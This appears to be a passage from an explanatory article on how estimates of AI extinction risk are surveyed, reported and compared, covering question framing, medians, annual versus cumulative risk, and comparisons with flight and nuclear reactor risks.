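Grace's group also polled about 570 members of the American public on how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They all answered in percentages, using a text box, a slider or one of several buttons that each covered a range, such as 5–25%.

People who had the buttons gave substantially lower answers. Nathan Young, who ran the poll with Grace, suspects that having separate buttons for less than 1% and 1–5% made low answers seem more acceptable. If so, the order-of-magnitude question suggested for the institute would have a similar problem, since it also has to show people a list of ranges.

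Each participant then read an argument about AI risk and gave a probability again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their number, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it. The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising estimates, which is surprising given how often people use it in public. The argument put the experts' probability at around 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. A reader of the results suggested this as the explanation, since most people who moved toward the experts' number would have lowered their own.

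That could be anchoring or sensible deference to people who know more, and the poll doesn't show which. Someone who quotes the 5% figure to the public may be giving a lower number than many listeners already had in mind, which may or may not make them less worried.

The poll was casual and had no careful error checking. Some of the answers are hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. A control argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, ranked third out of eleven for compellingness.

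### What a median of 5% means

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less and at least half answered 5% or more. Reporting this as "5% of researchers expect AI to cause human extinction" confuses a probability with a share of people and makes concern look like the view of a small minority.

In the 2022 survey, the median answer for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. It is also accurate, but sounds very different, to say that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Both statements are true because people like round numbers. At least 50% of respondents answered 5% or less, and 48% answered 10% or more, so at most 2% answered anything in between. If slightly more than 2% of respondents had written 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. This is a good reason not to read much into a gap between medians of 5% and 10%, including the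 one between the 2023 questions.

Confusing medians with averages also misleads readers. In the American poll, the median was 11% but the average was 24%, because very high answers raise an average much more than a median. Even Karger described the tournament experts' 6% for extinction from all causes as "averaged" across the experts, although the institute's announcement gives it as the median.

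In the 2023 survey, 95% of respondents answered one of three versions of the extinction question, and 97% answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. Some readers have mistakenly concluded that only a handful of researchers answered the extinction questions, because only about a quarter of respondents saw the version with a 100-year limit. AI Impacts explains that the others saw one of the other two versions.

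### Whether policy should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. The tournament's public survey shows how serious this problem can be. If a government estimated expected deaths by multiplying the probability of AI extinction by 8 billion people, it would get 160 million from the graduates' first answer (2%) and about 270 from their second (1 in 30 million). It could justify almost any level of spending by choosing the form of the question.

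Grace replies that policy depends on guesses anyway. A government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully has to guess how large the benefits and harms will be, and the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Grace also thinks the survey was worth doing because it showed that some people working in AI were worried about extinction, which many had assumed was false. But the FAQ calls the exact figures rough estimates and says that the right response is often a more dedicated analysis.

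The two positions are closer than they look, because the survey can show that many AI researchers take the risk seriously even if the 5% is imprecise, while a cost-benefit calculation needs a number that is at least roughly right. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events. In the interview, Karger suggested that anyone who puts such estimates into a model should add uncertainty to account for how the question was asked, but nobody yet knows how much to add for AI researchers' estimates.

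Surveys can also ask about policy directly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Respondents can answer that question without giving a probability such as 5% or 1 in 15 million, but "slowing or stopping" covers two very different policies.

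## Yearly and cumulative figures, and comparisons with planes and reactors

A probability of catastrophe means little without the period it covers. Annual risk is the chance that an event happens in one year, and cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at least once over a longer period. If the annual risk stays the same, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − annual risk, and the chance of getting through many years is that number multiplied by itself once for each year. So:

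cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − annual risk)^years

annual risk = 1 − (1 − cumulative risk)^(1/years)

| Stated probability | Equivalent annual risk | Cumulative risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in a century | 1 in 1,950 | 5% |
| 10% in a century | 1 in 950 | 10% |
| 10% in a decade | 1 in 95 | 65% |

The second row matches Ord's figure, and the third matches Hubinger's minimum. Ten decades at 10% each give a cumulative risk of 65%, not 100%, because each decade's risk applies only if people survived the earlier ones.

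### Constant yearly risk and AI

Constant yearly risk is a reasonable assumption for lightning, whose causes hardly change from year to year. It is a poor assumption for AI, because the risk depends on which systems exist and how well people control them. Suppose someone thinks that AI can't cause extinction in the next five years but might in the five after that. A 10% risk over the decade then means no risk in each of the first five years and about a 1 in 48 risk in each of the next five. Converting the 10% to a constant yearly risk gives about 1 in 95, which is too high for the first five years and too low for the rest.

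Extending a short forecast is even riskier. Someone might believe that the first superhuman systems will arrive within ten years, that there is a 10% chance they kill everyone soon afterwards, and that humanity is safe if they don't. That person's probability of extinction is 10% for both the decade and the century. Hubinger's statement therefore doesn't imply a 65% chance of extinction over a hundred years.

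A p(doom) without a deadline has no annual equivalent. A 5% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 195 a year, while the same 5% spread over a thousand years is about 1 in 19,500. An unlimited future doesn't allow an even spread, because with any constant annual risk above zero, the cumulative risk approaches 100%. A person who gives 5% with no deadline must therefore expect the yearly risk to fall towards zero at some point. The main 5% figure from the survey of AI researchers has no deadline, so a journalist would have to invent one to turn it into a yearly figure.

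### Do people's own estimates fit the formula?

In July 2018 a researcher polled 395 people in the United States about human extinction from any cause. Everyone gave a percentage for each of three periods, in random order.

| Period | Median answer | What 5% per century implies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 2.5% |
| 100 years | 5% | 5% |
| 500 years | 20% | 23% |

The conversion keeps answers in the same order, so the medians would have matched the last column if every respondent had assumed a constant yearly risk. The 500-year median is close, but the 50-year median is less than half the figure in that column. A person whose beliefs matched the medians would put the annual risk at about 1 in 5,000 for the first 50 years, 1 in 1,200 for the next 50 and 1 in 2,300 after that.

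The poll is weak evidence that people expect the danger to peak later this century or early in the next, though they may, and that view would be coherent. A third of respondents answered 0% for 50 years, and hardly anyone used fractions of a percent, so rounding probably lowered the shortest estimate. Two earlier polls of more than 200 people each used identical wording for a 50-year question, and their medians were 1% and 0.00001%. The safest conclusion is that people who see several deadlines side by side give larger numbers for longer ones.

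Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also gave forecasts for several deadlines. The last column below shows the probability by 2030 that each group's 2100 median would imply if the yearly risk were constant, counting eight years to 2030 and 78 to 2100.

| Group | AI extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 2030 figure under constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.3% |
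| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| Public, percentage form | 0.001% | 1% | 2% | 0.2% |

All three groups forecast much less risk in the first eight years than a constant risk would give, by a factor of about 15 for the experts and almost 400 for the superforecasters. But the experts' 1.1% for 2050 matches a constant risk. These forecasts were made before the release of ChatGPT, and the same people might now put much more of the risk before 2030.

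### Whether a longer period sounds worse

Studies usually find that people given a numerical risk see it as greater when the figure covers a longer period. In 1978 the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested this on 79 people, mostly students, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*. About 1 in 3.5 million car trips in the US ended in a fatal accident, and about 1 in 100,000 caused a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or roughly 40,000 trips, the chances rise to about 1% and 33%. Of the people who read the single-trip figures, 10% expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of those who read the lifetime figures expected to wear one more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

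The two groups also read opposite advice. The single-trip group read that belts were "just not necessary" and the lifetime group that they were "quite important", so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the time period. Participants also reported only what they expected to do.

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found an effect in the same direction for floods. In two studies, people who read about the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, saw more danger than people who read about one year. This is unsurprising, because a flood with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years.

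People may also ignore probabilities below a certain level. The seat-belt paper describes a farming game in which players could insure against several hazards with the same average loss. Only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing the farm, but 73% insured against a 25% chance of a small loss. If readers treat AI risk this way, they could ignore "1 in 950 a year" but not "10% in a century". Slovic and his coauthors noted one exception, people's strong reaction to the unlikely event of a reactor accident. They thought critics of nuclear power believed that a catastrophe was quite probable.

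Time can also be the neglected denominator. Bonner and Newell had 48 students rate eleven causes of death in two sessions a week apart, with deaths given per day in one session and per year in the other. The rates were practically the same, but the yearly version was rated higher on average, 14.53 against 13.23 on a scale from 0 to 25. For cancer, 36,500 deaths a year seemed slightly worse than 100 a day. But 18 of the 48 students rated the daily version higher.

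*When a Day Means More than a Year* (Chandran and Menon, 2004) had found the opposite. Students who read that a significant number of people catch mononucleosis "every day" put their own risk at 22 out of 100 on average, compared with 5 for those who read "every year". But the text gave no counts, and Bonner and Newell suggest that readers used the word "day" to guess how large a "significant number" was. Most people seem to react to the number when a text gives one.

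If so, readers may treat "10% within a decade" and "10% within a century" as nearly the same claim, even though the first implies a yearly risk ten times as high, assuming the risk is constant from year to year. None of these experiments tested that comparison directly. A near deadline might also frighten people regardless of the yearly risk.

### The deadline that moved

An episode in September 2026 shows how easily a deadline changes when people repeat a probability. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon in the post that gave the figure of over 10% "within the next decade".

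In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger's post word for word, but a few lines later restated the claim as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". Perhaps Shendruk read "the next decade", which runs from September 2026 to September 2036, as "this decade". Under constant yearly risk, 10% by September 2036 implies only about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubled the stated near-term risk. Shendruk was arguing that the number is a hunch nobody should trust, so this was hardly an attempt to frighten readers.

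The number alone can't explain the panic. Axios points out that Geoffrey Hinton had already put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Harford wonders whether people reacted differently this time because the post came shortly after an AI-powered hack of the company Hugging Face, or even because of the cheerful exclamation mark in Hubinger's post.

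Harford also doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI and preventing disasters. In one example, Harford describes a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless, because the planners hadn't asked whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would supply that power. By the same reasoning, a government that knew p(doom) was exactly 10% still wouldn't know which failure to guard against.

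This is a good objection to using p(doom) for planning, but a weaker one to stating the number in public. Hubinger's 10% did start a conversation, and Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a briefing for other senators on the dangers of AI. Forecasts of smaller disasters might serve Harford's purpose better. Harford notes that people can observe whether these disasters happen, and that they may reveal something about the larger risks.

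### One in ten flights

Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, a one-in-10 chance that "the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe". Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the denominator of 10 refers to.

Aviation accident rates are usually given per flight. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, recorded four fatal accidents among 38 million flights in 2025, or about one per 9 million. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight among 38.7 million, partly because the two bodies include different flights. Definitions can therefore change a single year's figure by a factor of two, even when there are plenty of cases to count. Over the five years to 2025, IATA's rate was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights.

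A nervous passenger who hears the Boeing announcement at the gate will probably take 1 in 10 as the chance of a fatal accident on each flight, which would mean more than 10,000 fatal accidents a day. The same figure would be an extraordinarily good safety record if it were the chance of even one fatal accident anywhere during the life of a new generation of aircraft. At IATA's five-year rate, the world's airlines should expect about seven fatal accidents a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 99.9%.

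A fairer comparison uses the risk to one person over the same period. Someone who takes ten flights a year for a decade has about a 1 in 56,000 chance of being on a flight with a fatal accident. Hubinger's 10% is 5,600 times as high. Axios is therefore right that nobody would accept such odds from an airline, but calculating the difference requires a specified time period and the risk to one person.

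The choice of unit can reverse a trend. According to ICAO, fatal accidents per million flights fell by 60% between 2024 and 2025, but deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 to 78, mainly because one accident killed 260 people.

### Reactor-years

Nuclear engineers usually state accident risks per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In January 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency listed 415 reactors in operation and 23 in suspended operation, and the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* lists 442 operable reactors. With 440 reactors and independent accidents, the chance of at least one serious accident worldwide is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^440, or about 4.3%, in a year and about 36% over a decade.

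Compared with an AI estimate of 10% in a century, or 1 in 950 a year, nuclear power looks about ten times safer per reactor but about forty times more dangerous for the whole fleet, at roughly 1 in 23 a year. A writer can get either result without using a false number. The fleet is the better match because the AI figure also covers the whole world, but the outcomes are still very different, since a reactor accident can ruin a region and the AI estimate is about the end of humanity or of its prospects.

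The numbers also rest on different evidence. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, explains that regulators require a jetliner's critical systems to average more than a billion hours between failures. Testing one system for that long would take more than 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and combine the results in a model. For example, if an accident would require two independent parts to fail, they multiply the two probabilities of failure. Airlines then fly thousands of nearly identical planes for years, which shows whether the prediction was right.

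Reactors are too few and too varied for such a check. Downer adds that the safety assessments for Fukushima contained mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and whether backup generators could fail together. A reactor figure is therefore largely a calculation, and an AI figure is a belief with even less evidence to test it against. Printing "1 in 5.6 million", "1 in 10,000" and "1 in 10" in the same column makes them look equally reliable.

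### The case for comparing anyway

The philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price uses commercial flights to set the level at which a risk deserves attention. Assuming about three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day, the rate is roughly 1 per 10 million flights. Price suggests this as a "very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

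This comparison mixes a rate per flight with the probability of a single event, but the mismatch matters less for a threshold than for a ranking. A 5% probability is 500,000 times Price's bound, and no sensible change of unit would close that gap. The superforecasters' median for 2030, 1 in a million, is still ten times the bound. Only the public's 1 in 30 million, from the form that asked for "1 in X", falls below it.

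Price uses the Space Shuttle *Challenger* to answer the complaint that AI risk has no objective probabilities. The shuttle had no large statistical trials either. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100 launches, and the engineers' judgment was worth hearing. This is a good reply to people who dismiss a risk for lack of data, but the engineers had designed and tested the parts they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the AI systems that most of these forecasts are about.

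The harder objection is that the principle might forbid almost anything if someone can imagine a terrible enough result. Fatal accidents in IATA's 2025 figures killed about 50 people each on average. If the acceptable probability shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed 8 billion people would have to be rarer than about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion, and nobody could show that of any new technology. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general but replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny". That reply works if the estimate is 5%, but much less well for someone who sincerely believes the probability is 1 in 30 million.

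### The case against

Communication researchers have long argued about comparisons between unlike risks. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues asked four groups of people to judge 14 statements that a chemical plant manager might make to worried neighbors. Comparisons with unrelated risks did better than critics had expected. In *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Slovic, Kraus and Covello replied that the statement making such a comparison was presented only as a way to give a sense of the size of the risk. They thought it was a mistake to use a comparison to show that a risk is *acceptable*, because people also care about things like benefits and choice.

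They supported this with a mock trial. The 117 participants acted as jurors in a case against a company whose asbestos had exposed students at a school to an added lifetime risk of 0.23 deaths per million. Some also saw a table of larger risks, including 11 deaths per million from eating peanut butter every day and 170 from diet soda. Others saw the table and then read an expert's criticism of it.

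| Information | Average perceived risk (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos risk only | 3.53 | 54% |
| With comparisons | 2.48 | 30% |
| With comparisons and criticism | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons had a strong effect, but on average it disappeared when someone challenged them. Verdicts were harder to change once people had given them. When the first group saw the table afterwards, 21 of the 30 people lowered their risk ratings and the average fell to 2.13, but only two switched from guilty to not guilty. The trial was artificial and the groups were small, so the exact percentages shouldn't be relied on too heavily.

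These comparisons were all meant to reassure people, whereas the Boeing comparison is meant to alarm them, and the mock trial can't show whether criticism would cancel an alarming comparison as easily. The critical expert's main points would make the AI risk look worse. The expert argued that children don't choose to breathe asbestos at school and that even a small risk is unacceptable without benefits to justify it. Airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from it, but an extinction would also kill people who never use AI. A stronger criticism of the Boeing comparison would be that the risk of flying, unlike the risk of extinction from AI, can be calculated from past crashes.
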